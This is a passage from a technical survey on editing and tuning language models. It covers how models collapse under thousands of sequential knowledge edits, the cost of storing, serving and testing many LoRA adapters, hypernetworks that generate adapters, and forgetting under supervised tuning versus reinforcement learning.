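To address the problem of related beliefs, Chen and colleagues draw on the philosophy of belief revision and argue that an edit should contain the reasons for a new answer as well as the answer. They give the model the question, the correct answer and a reference text, have it write an explanation, and use that explanation as the target of the edit. This improved performance by up to 11.3% across several models and editing methods. Including the explanation makes each edit longer and makes editing more like ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples.

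## What happens when thousands of edits are made to one model?

Making many separate edits to the same weights can ruin a model, sometimes after fewer than 50 edits with ROME and MEMIT. Newer methods keep a model's benchmark scores fairly stable through 10,000 or even 20,000 edits, but most of the evidence that the new facts last comes from tests that are much easier than answering a question.

MEMIT could write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single calculation, so the number of facts is only part of the difficulty. The worst damage comes from sequential editing, in which a developer edits the model, finds more errors and edits it again. Anyone who maintains a model in daily use would need to edit it this way.

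### How soon the models fail

In their QAEdit tests, Yang and colleagues found that the better methods correct a single error about half the time. They also made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, then asked all the questions again and judged the model's freely written answers as before.

| Correct after 1,000 edits | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (short fine-tuning runs) | 53.1% | 45.4% | 22.9% |
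| WISE | 19.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

The paper reports an average of about 9% without FT-M, but the figures in its table give that average only when FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is under 3%. FT-M also did a lot of damage. On a test of whether editing preserved answers to unrelated questions, the three models edited with FT-M scored 7%, 20% and 0.4%.

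In another test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate fell sharply as they added later batches. The later batches were also less successful from the start. MEMIT's best result came from making all 1,000 edits in one batch, but this was still below 30%.

In their medical study, Chen and colleagues found that edits also damaged unrelated abilities. Before editing, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 51.9% on TriviaQA and 77.9% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. After 50 medical edits with MEMIT, it scored zero on both and produced unreadable text, such as random punctuation. A smaller Llama model also fell to zero on both. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 65.9% on GSM8K after 50 edits, but only 1.1% after 100. Scores on the medical questions also collapsed when the edits were made by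 training LoRA adapters one edit at a time, rather than by calculating the weight changes as MEMIT does.

### Why the damage builds up

One cause is overfitting: the model becomes far too certain of each new fact. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts from its pretraining, 0.77 to facts edited with MEMIT, and 0.99 to facts edited with a batch version of ROME. The model will state a fact if it is the most likely answer, which makes much of this extra certainty unnecessary.

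A second cause is growth in the norm of the edited matrix. The norm measures a matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A matrix whose only non-zero numbers are 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the norms of the edited matrices had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT.

A model adds together the outputs of its layers, so a layer with a much larger output outweighs the others. Before editing, the feed-forward part of layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total size of these outputs. Afterwards, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85%. These larger outputs help the model produce the edited facts, but they hide what the other layers have computed.

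The largest increases must come from large changes rather than small, steady additions. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked one matrix in GPT-J through 100 batches of 100 MEMIT edits, and its norm rose from 106 to 20,947. Even if every batch had pushed the matrix in the same direction, the average batch must have changed it by about twice its original norm. The changes probably grow as editing continues, because each calculation starts from a model that earlier edits have already distorted.

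Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to cause this growth. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler norm, the sum of the absolute values. Sequential editing of GPT2-XL raised this norm by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

A third cause is damage to the matrix's dominant singular directions, which are the input and output directions of the strongest parts of its singular value decomposition. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the parts that supply the top 5% of the total strength in Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices, the model retained about 63% of its performance on language-understanding tasks. Adding random noise to the strongest parts badly damaged performance, while adding the same amount to the weakest parts did little harm.

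In a later test, the model received 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 batches. It kept working for about ten batches but had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth, when its dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The noise experiment makes it more likely that this rotation caused the collapse, which the timing alone would not prove.

An edit can keep a matrix's norm stable and still damage the model. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, edit a matrix by multiplying it by a rotation, which leaves its norm unchanged. A random rotation would also preserve the norm but scramble the layer's output, so their method looks for the rotation that best fits the new facts while changing the layer's output for other text as little as possible. They report that it preserves about 96% of general abilities.

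### AlphaEdit avoids the directions that stored facts use

AlphaEdit collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the input directions that those keys do not use, and restricts each edit to these directions (a null-space projection).

The two-dimensional example used for ROME illustrates the calculation. The edit should add 1 to the second number of the value stored under the key (1, 0), without changing the value stored under the protected key (0.6, 0.8). The direction at right angles to the protected key is (0.8, −0.6). An edit along this direction adds a fixed multiple of 0.8a − 0.6b to the second number of the value for any key (a, b). For the protected key, this expression is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so its value stays the same. For (1, 0) it is 0.8, so multiplying by 1.25 adds the required 1.

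Real layers have less free space. Each edited matrix in Llama-3-8B takes 14,336 numbers as input, and 100,000 keys will leave almost no direction completely unused. The software therefore has to treat barely used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate.

AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT in the medical study. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the larger Llama model scored 48.4% on TriviaQA and 76.5% on GSM8K, only slightly below its original scores. But its accuracy on other medical questions fell by 9.5%, and Qwen's fell by 28.3%. When Zhang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model's general abilities collapsed after about 8,000.

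### ENCORE stops earlier and limits the change

Gupta and colleagues' method, ENCORE, addresses overfitting and norm growth separately. To limit overfitting, it stops the gradient descent for each new value as soon as the new answer is the most likely one in every context used in that optimization. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, early stopping lowered the average probability of an edited fact from 0.77 to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3.

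ENCORE then adds a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's formula:

Δ = R · Kᵀ · (C₀ + K·Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT moved the value for (1, 0) halfway to its target. With the penalty added at λ = 1, the edit moves it only a third of the way.

After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, plain MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one for 49.7% of the edits. Early stopping raised this to 65.8%, the penalty alone to 85.7%, and both together to 88.8%. The model also kept its original performance on six general tasks, including sentiment analysis and a broad knowledge test.

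### REVIVE protects the strongest directions

REVIVE, a method by Zhang and colleagues, filters a weight change after another method has calculated it. It splits the change into pieces, each linking one input direction of the matrix to one output direction, and deletes every piece in which either direction is dominant.

For example, suppose a matrix multiplies the first number of its input by 3 and the second by 1, so that the first direction is dominant. An editing method proposes adding this matrix:

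| | From first input | From second input |
|---|---|---|
| To first output | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| To second output | 0.3 | 0.4 |

REVIVE keeps only the 0.4, because the other three numbers either read from the dominant direction or write to it.

Zhang and colleagues protected the directions that supply the top 10% of the matrix's total strength. After 10,000 edits, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on general tasks. In GPT-J, the norm reached 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 with plain MEMIT. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and REVIVE, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 91.9% of the edits.

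Protecting more of the matrix makes it harder to edit. When the protected share rose from 10% to 30%, the success rate of edits to Llama-3-8B fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, but the model preferred the true answer for 72% of similar subjects, up from 62%.

### HiEdit trains networks to make the edits

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, train one network to choose which layers to edit for each fact and another to calculate the changes. They train both on long sequences of edits, with a reward that falls when the model forgets recent edits or changes its predictions on unrelated text. This prepares the networks for the forgetting and unintended changes that make simpler methods fail, but it requires a separate training run before the first edit. The training set for one of their two datasets contains about 20,000 facts.

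On Llama-3-8B, HiEdit chooses half of the candidate matrices to edit for each fact. After 8,000 edits, choosing them at random had an 81% success rate, close to the 84% for the comparable version of HiEdit. HiEdit's main advantage was on unrelated questions, where it scored 42%, compared with 30% to 34% for random choices. But the unedited model scored 39%, so this score doesn't measure how many of the model's original answers stayed the same.

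### What the success scores measure

The main scores for ENCORE and REVIVE come from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. Like the scores in ROME's original tests, they measure only whether the new answer became more probable than the old one. A ruined model that chooses at random would score about 50%, so plain MEMIT's 49.7% after 10,000 edits is no better than chance.

A stricter test requires the new answer to be the model's most likely output. It reverses the order of two methods on Llama-3-8B after 8,000 single edits:

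| Method | New answer beats the old one | New answer is the most likely |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 73.1% | 11.6% |
| HiEdit | 66.5% | 31.7% |

Even the stricter test, unlike QAEdit, does not have the model write a full answer on its own. The HiEdit paper prints a few freely written answers. After 20,000 edits, HiEdit's model still named Bethlehem Steel as the builder of a warship, one of the first facts edited, while AlphaEdit's model wrote gibberish. These examples are encouraging for HiEdit but too few to give a success rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the newer, stricter tests of editing.

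The number of separate weight changes may matter more than the number of facts. On ZsRE, an easier set of questions, AlphaEdit scored 90.6% when Zhang and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in 100 batches. It scored 16.2% with the same model in the HiEdit study, which made 8,000 edits one by one. The results for ENCORE and REVIVE also come mainly from batches of 100, so they may not apply to a developer who makes each correction as soon as it arrives.

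The repaired models had also lost more knowledge than their general benchmark scores suggest. Before editing, Llama-3-8B rated the true answer as more likely than the false one for about 90% of the similar subjects that the edits should not affect. The figure was 60% after 10,000 edits with ENCORE and 57% after 20,000 with MEMIT and REVIVE. Guessing would give 50%, so most of this knowledge had become unreliable. CounterFact may exaggerate the problem because all its edits add falsehoods, and real corrections might do less harm to related facts.

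### Ten thousand edits or one fine-tuning run

Making a large set of edits should take longer than fine-tuning on the same facts. At ENCORE's 3.35 seconds per edit, 10,000 edits take about 9 hours. MEMIT with REVIVE takes about 8.3 seconds per edit, or about 23 hours for 10,000 edits.

Suppose the developer writes each fact in ten ways, at 20 tokens each, and trains on all of them five times in a single fine-tuning run. That is 1,000 tokens per fact, or 10 million for 10,000 facts. By the earlier estimates, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model would then take 20 minutes of arithmetic, and LoRA would take 13. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, LoRA would finish in a little over 2 hours. Editing is slower because it runs a separate optimisation for each fact, which can involve about 16,000 tokens.

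These estimates don't show that the fine-tuned model would answer as well. FT-M and the medical study's LoRA runs are poor evidence of how ordinary fine-tuning would do, because they trained on one fact before moving on to the next. Ordinary fine-tuning mixes the facts and returns to each several times, which should make it harder for later facts to overwrite earlier ones. But FT-M did worse when Yang and colleagues gave it larger batches, perhaps because it lowered the average loss without learning every fact.

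A developer can also avoid accumulated damage by keeping a list of all corrections and, when new ones arrive, applying the whole list to the original weights, either by fine-tuning or as one MEMIT batch. This gives up the main convenience of editing, which is that one correction takes only seconds.

The criticism that editing scales poorly is therefore largely correct for a long series of separate edits. Newer methods largely prevent total collapse, at least when edits are made in batches, but they have not been shown to make a model reliably state thousands of edited facts in its own answers. How well editing scales with model size is less clear, because the largest model in these studies has only 13 billion weights. Editing is still quick and takes little computing for a handful of urgent corrections, but a developer with thousands of corrections has good reason to try a single fine-tuning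 run first.

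## What does it cost to keep many tuned versions of one model?

With adapters, 10,000 tuned versions of a small model fit on one ordinary disk, and a single server can run more than a hundred of them at once, at roughly half the speed it reaches with a few. Edits to the same weights interfere with one another, as the damage from sequential editing shows. Separate versions avoid this, but someone has to store, run and test each one, and smaller adapters need no less testing.

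### Storing ten thousand versions

A model with 1.7 billion weights takes 3.4 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so 10,000 full copies take 34 terabytes. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on all the matrices in the layers of Qwen3-1.7B has about 17 million weights and takes 35 megabytes. Ten thousand of these adapters take 350 gigabytes, plus 3.4 gigabytes for one copy of the base model.

Adapters save proportionally more storage on larger models, because doubling a matrix's width and height quadruples its number of weights but only doubles the number in its adapter. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the adapter is about 100 times smaller than the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, it is about 190 times smaller, at 84 megabytes compared with 16 gigabytes.

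Disk space is cheap compared with memory on the chips that run the model. An 80-gigabyte chip can hold 23 full copies of the small model, or one copy and about 2,000 adapters, if it holds nothing else. Keeping all 10,000 full copies in memory would take 435 chips, which would cost $870 an hour at $2 per chip.

Some uses need one version of the model per person. *Small Is Enough* (2026), for example, trains an adapter on each user's writing so that the model can turn AI-edited text back into that user's style, and stores only the adapter.

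### Running many adapters on one server

Servers write hundreds of answers at once so that they can share each reading of the weights. This doesn't work if every answer needs a different full model. With adapters it mostly still works, because a layer's output for request i is

yᵢ = W·xᵢ + (α/r) · Bᵢ(Aᵢ·xᵢ)

The server computes W·xᵢ for all requests in one large multiplication, then adds each request's own small term. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the small terms can't be included in that multiplication because they use different matrices.

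A server could instead merge an adapter into W. LMSYS (2023), a research group, found merging efficient when there is only one adapter. With more than one, the server has to rewrite the weights each time it switches adapters, and the other users have to wait.

*Punica* (2023) introduced a program for the chip that groups requests by adapter and processes the groups side by side. The base model is already in memory, so a new version needs only its A and B. *S-LoRA* (2023) added a shared memory pool for adapters and conversations, and served thousands of adapters from one machine. SGLang, a current serving program, uses techniques from both, according to its documentation, and can also load adapters while the chip is computing.

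A large collection doesn't have to be in the chip's memory all at once. *MinT* (2026), a report from Mind Lab, describes a catalogue of a million rank-1 adapters, kept in shared storage, for a model with 30 billion weights. One server with four chips held up to 550 of them in its ordinary memory and used 64 different ones in a single batch. When memory fills up, the server removes some adapters and reloads them when someone requests them again.

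Reloading is slow when many users want different adapters that aren't loaded. The server loaded 16 of them one after another, at about 1.4 seconds each, so the last was ready after 23 seconds. Much of the delay came from the number of pieces in each file. Packing 37,248 pieces into 672 made loading more than eight times as fast, even though the file became slightly larger.

Loading new adapters can also delay answers to other users. Before Mind Lab added 16 new adapters and used them immediately, 95% of existing users' requests began to receive an answer within 0.5 seconds. Afterwards, that limit rose to 21 seconds. Mind Lab solved this by loading new adapters gradually in the background and offering them only when they were ready, which took almost seven minutes for 32 adapters.

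### How much speed the adapters cost

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured vLLM, a widely used serving program, in a version released in September 2026. An H100 wrote 256 answers at once, and the researchers varied how many different adapters those answers used:

| Median time for each step of one token per answer | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
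| Mistral-7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

Most of this slowdown is avoidable. If the adapters on the smaller model had rank 16, reading all 128 would take only about 2 milliseconds per step. Li and colleagues attribute much of the rest to how vLLM divides the work. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough blocks of work to serve the whole batch. An adapter with 10 of the 256 requests needs one block but gets 16, and the chip still has to schedule the 15 empty ones.

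Matching the number of blocks to the requests and using better block settings raised throughput with 128 adapters by a factor of 2.3 on the smaller model and 2.4 on the larger one, without changing what the adapters compute. The 128 adapters were separately stored copies of four trained ones, which should not affect the timing.

The researchers gained more speed by switching off each adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. Together, the two changes raised throughput by factors of 2.6 and 3.0, but accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. How early the adapter can stop depends on the task. With the smaller model, stopping after one token reduced accuracy on medical questions by 0.6 points. On science questions, using the adapter only to read the prompt lowered accuracy from 90% to 53%.

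### Changing the adapter during a conversation

For every earlier token in a conversation, each layer of a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Attention uses them to look back at that token, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. An adapter usually changes the matrices that produce keys and values, or earlier layers whose output feeds into them. If the server switches adapters during a conversation, the cached keys and values no longer match what the model would compute, so the server has to process the conversation again.

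In *LiveLoRA*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 3 billion weights took 41 milliseconds to reprocess a conversation of about 2,000 tokens and 919 milliseconds to reprocess one of about 33,000.

LiveLoRA avoids most of this work by putting adapters only in the model's last block of layers. The input u to that block then stays the same when the adapter changes. For the matrices that produce keys and values, LiveLoRA also fixes A, so that a new version changes only B. The server stores the base model's key, k̂ = W·u, and the short list z = A·u for each token. Leaving aside the constant scale and the adjustment for the token's position, the new key is

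k_new = k̂ + B_new·z

If k̂ is 2.0 and z is 0.5, changing B from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the key from 2.2 to 2.3. The server updates the values the same way, then runs only the latest token through the last block again. For the longest conversation, this took 18 milliseconds, about 51 times faster than reprocessing it.

LiveLoRA's extra bookkeeping makes ordinary text generation about 5% slower. For a conversation of 8,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues estimate that it saves time overall only if a new version arrives at least every 600 tokens or so. It therefore suits an agent that keeps learning as it works, but not a company that updates an adapter once a week.

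They tested it with random weight changes, so nobody yet knows how well such restricted adapters learn. In Ko's experiment, training only the upper half of a model's layers gave almost no improvement, which is a reason to doubt that these adapters would learn well.

Switching between adapters, for example to have a second one check the first one's answer, needs a different method. *Activated LoRA* (2025) changes keys and values only for tokens that come after the adapter is switched on, so every adapter can use the base model's cache for the earlier text. But an adapter can't reuse the cache for text that another adapter wrote. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) built the method into vLLM and found shorter delays and higher throughput in multi-turn conversations.

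### Generating an adapter without training it

Storing and running an adapter takes little memory and compute, but someone normally has to collect examples and train it. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce each new version without this step. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents one that generates a LoRA adapter from a description of a task in a single pass.

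The hypernetwork takes a list of numbers representing the description, plus learned codes for a layer and a matrix, and outputs A and B for that matrix. During training, the software inserts the generated adapter into the frozen base model, measures the loss on examples of the task, and passes the gradient back through the adapter to the hypernetwork. The largest version had 55 million weights and was trained on 479 tasks, each with 128 descriptions.

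Charakorn and colleagues then gave it descriptions of tests that were not among those tasks, with Mistral-7B as the base model:

| Method | Average of eight tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 60.0% | 40.9% |
| Task description in the prompt | 65.8% | 40.9% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 71.9% | 47.5% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 73.9% | 45.8% |
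| Adapter trained on the test's own examples | 75.8% | 53.5% |

On six of the eight tests, the individually trained adapters average 80.9% and the generated ones 74.2%. On the other two, the trained adapters overfitted their examples and scored 12 to 13 points below the generated ones, which narrows the average gap across all eight tests to about two points. One ordinary adapter shared by all tasks does nearly as well as the generated adapters, and better on GSM8K. A company should therefore check whether its customers need separate versions.

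A hypernetwork can also compress existing adapters by learning to reproduce them. It matched nine adapters almost exactly, but with hundreds, performance fell to about 65% of the originals'. A hypernetwork trained this way could not generate useful adapters for new tasks.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from some of the same researchers, and a similar system called SHINE turn a document into an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the document without it in the prompt. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), Zhong, Wu and colleagues train their own version by having the base model answer questions with the document in the prompt. They then train the system to generate an adapter that lets the same model produce matching output probabilities without the document. Their adapters did better than those of earlier hypernetworks, but worse than giving the model the document.

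In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found that SHINE, after its general training, did not reliably preserve the content of skills (written instructions for a kind of task). SHINE reproduced skills better after they trained it further on about 101,000 of them, with extra weight on code, steps and instructions.

### When a hypernetwork pays for itself

A hypernetwork must be trained before it can produce its first adapter. *LatentSkill* (2026) trained one with SHINE's design for a base model with 8 billion weights, making ten passes over 171,000 skill documents (about 300 million tokens) on eight H100s.

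Training the hypernetwork takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, not counting its own arithmetic. The frozen model reads 3 billion tokens (2N FLOPs per token), then reproduces them while a gradient is passed back through it (4N per token). At the speed assumed for the fine-tuning runs, this takes 100 accelerator-hours, or $200. An ordinary LoRA run on 10 million tokens takes 13 minutes, so the hypernetwork must produce about 450 adapters before it saves computation. It may be worthwhile for far fewer adapters if it also saves people from writing examples.

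Generated adapters can even beat individually trained ones when examples are scarce. In *LatentSkill*, the training data for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, consisted of only 237 successful attempts spread over five skills:

| Method | Success on familiar settings | Success on new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Adapter trained for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% |
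| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| SHINE | 59.3% | 61.2% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% |

A separate adapter learns only from the few attempts at its own skill, while a hypernetwork learns from the attempts at every skill. LatentSkill's hypernetwork was also trained on the 171,000 documents, which probably explains part of its lead.

### Merging generated adapters

A system that writes an adapter for every document soon has a large collection, and some questions need several documents. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tried combining the finished adapters into one of the original size. The paper's own method instead merges the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents before the hypernetwork writes the adapter. The paper scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

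| Documents in one adapter | Doc-to-LoRA, weights averaged | Doc-to-LoRA, summaries merged | SHINE, weights averaged | SHINE, summaries merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 |

With a separate adapter for each document, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE scored 56.8. Even the better method therefore loses about half or more of the score at ten documents.

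Adding the adapters without averaging is worse. SHINE's score fell to 12.2 with two documents and to zero with five. Yang and colleagues found that SHINE's adapters for different documents point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The sum of ten vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine similarity c has length √(10 + 90c), which is 3.2 for unrelated vectors and 9.5 at SHINE's average similarity. Adding the adapters therefore greatly exaggerates what they have in common. Averaging ten adapters corrects the length but keeps only a tenth of what is specific to each document.

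Merging may work better for related skills than for separate facts. *LatentSkill* reports that adding adapters works if the developer first splits the skills into matching components, so that a shared component counts only once. In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to generate a new adapter from written feedback after each failed attempt at a task. They report that merging the adapters from many tasks produces one that also helps with new tasks.

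### Testing every version

A small adapter can change a model's behaviour as much as a large one, so it needs the same tests. If 10,000 versions each answered 1,000 questions in 500 tokens per answer, they would generate 5 billion tokens. Li and colleagues found that vLLM generated about 2,800 tokens a second with 128 adapters and a model of 3 billion weights. At that speed, one H100 would need about 500 hours, which would cost $1,000.

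Thorough testing costs far more. In the DPO study by Mahadik and colleagues, evaluation took an average of 36 H100-hours for each setting tried on a model with 1.7 billion weights. At that rate, testing 10,000 versions would cost about $700,000, although the study included extra tests that a company could skip. Having a person read 20 answers from each version, at one minute per answer, would add about 3,300 hours. A company would have to repeat much of this work whenever the base model changed.

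Choosing between versions with a small test can lead to the wrong choice. Mind Lab used a small set of legal tasks to screen different ways of training an adapter, then ran the full benchmark on the promising ones. One candidate got the highest score yet on the small set, but the team rejected it because it scored 48.6% on the full benchmark, slightly below an earlier version's 48.9%.

Testing is an expense for prompts and steering vectors too. A company that wrote 10,000 different prompts or steering vectors would have as many behaviours to test as one that kept 10,000 tuned versions of a model.

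## Does tuning for one task help or harm behaviour on others?

Tuning a model for one task can improve its behaviour on others, damage it or leave it unchanged. Developers can often avoid most of the damage by choosing gentle training settings or by training on the model's own outputs, but they have to test the older abilities to check that these have survived. Making a wanted behaviour carry over to new situations is harder. In one case, training a model to give ethical advice improved its conduct in dilemmas it faced itself, but researchers at the same company say that such training often works only in narrow settings.

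### Why one change can have three effects

All of a model's tasks share its weights, so a training step for one task can affect any of the others. If a small step follows the gradient of task A's loss, the loss on task B changes by about

−η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

Here η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the products. Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01 and A's gradient is (2, 1). The step lowers A's own loss by 0.05. Its effect on another task depends on that task's gradient:

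| Gradient of the other task | Dot product with A's gradient | Change in the other task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.01 |

Training on one task can therefore carry over to other tasks, leave them unaffected, or make the model worse at them. A single run can have all three effects on different tasks. The formula covers only one small step, and nobody can apply it to a task they haven't thought of, so in practice developers have to test the model.

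Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities "forgetting". Forgetting is usually milder than the collapse that follows a long series of weight edits, but it can still cancel the benefit of tuning.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested abilities the model already had, such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Because training settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between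 learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

Scores on the older tests hardly changed when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised tuning. They fell most when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern when researchers trained it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

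*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a trained skill survives a change of rules. In a card game, a Llama model with 11 billion weights had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to use left and right in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

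| Success under the changed rule | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are for single steps, and 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a few turns. The model probably kept giving compass directions, which would mean it had learned a habit too strongly rather than lost the ability to navigate. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only 3 to 4 points in the card game. It also needed supervised tuning first, to make the model answer in a consistent format.

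Later work has looked for the cause in the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples so that models that process images generalise better after supervised tuning.

### Why training on the model's own outputs helps

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it already had some chance of giving. Supervised examples may come from a person or another model, so they can pull the model being trained towards answers it would rarely have given. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this difference explains the forgetting.

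For example, suppose a question has two right answers, A and B. The table shows three ways the model could change so that it always answers correctly, and how far each moves it from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_new · log(p_new / p_old).

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of a wrong answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
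| Trained on its own right answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trained on examples that always give A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Trained on examples that always give B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Keeping only a model's own correct answers leaves their relative proportions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution of answers that is always correct is closer to the original model's. They extend the proof to reinforcement learning under simplifying assumptions that real networks may not meet.

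They tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. When averaged over the new model's answers, as in the table above, it accounted for 93%. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

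The researchers then calculated which correct answers would keep the network closest to its starting point and used them as supervised examples. Trained this way, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm, though the task was very simple. In language models, distance from the starting point accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

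Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised tuning by making wrong answers less likely. To test whether this or training on the model's own answers explains the reduced forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own right answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. One that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot about as much as ordinary supervised tuning. In a separate study, Howard Chen and colleagues also attributed the reduced forgetting to the model's own data, according to *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026).

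Another possible cause is that supervised tuning makes a model copy everything in an example, including details that don't matter. Morris and colleagues point out that an example answer doesn't show which of its features made it right. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a very simple model that outputs one token, that learning the style of correct examples can shift the model's decisions on earlier tasks, even when all the tasks follow the same underlying rule.

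*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task, but that the model learned the new task more slowly.

### A lower learning rate can close much of the gap

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that supervised tuning looks bad partly because researchers choose its settings for performance on the new task alone. When they tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1 percentage point but kept its score on older abilities 9 points higher. In a test with a Llama model, suitable settings let supervised tuning match GRPO on the new task with almost no forgetting.

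They then compared supervised tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method designed to reduce forgetting. In SDFT, the model answers a question itself, while a slowly updated copy of it also sees the example answer. The model learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token of its own answer. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on nine groups of older abilities:

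| New task | Method | Gain on new task, points | Loss on older abilities, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

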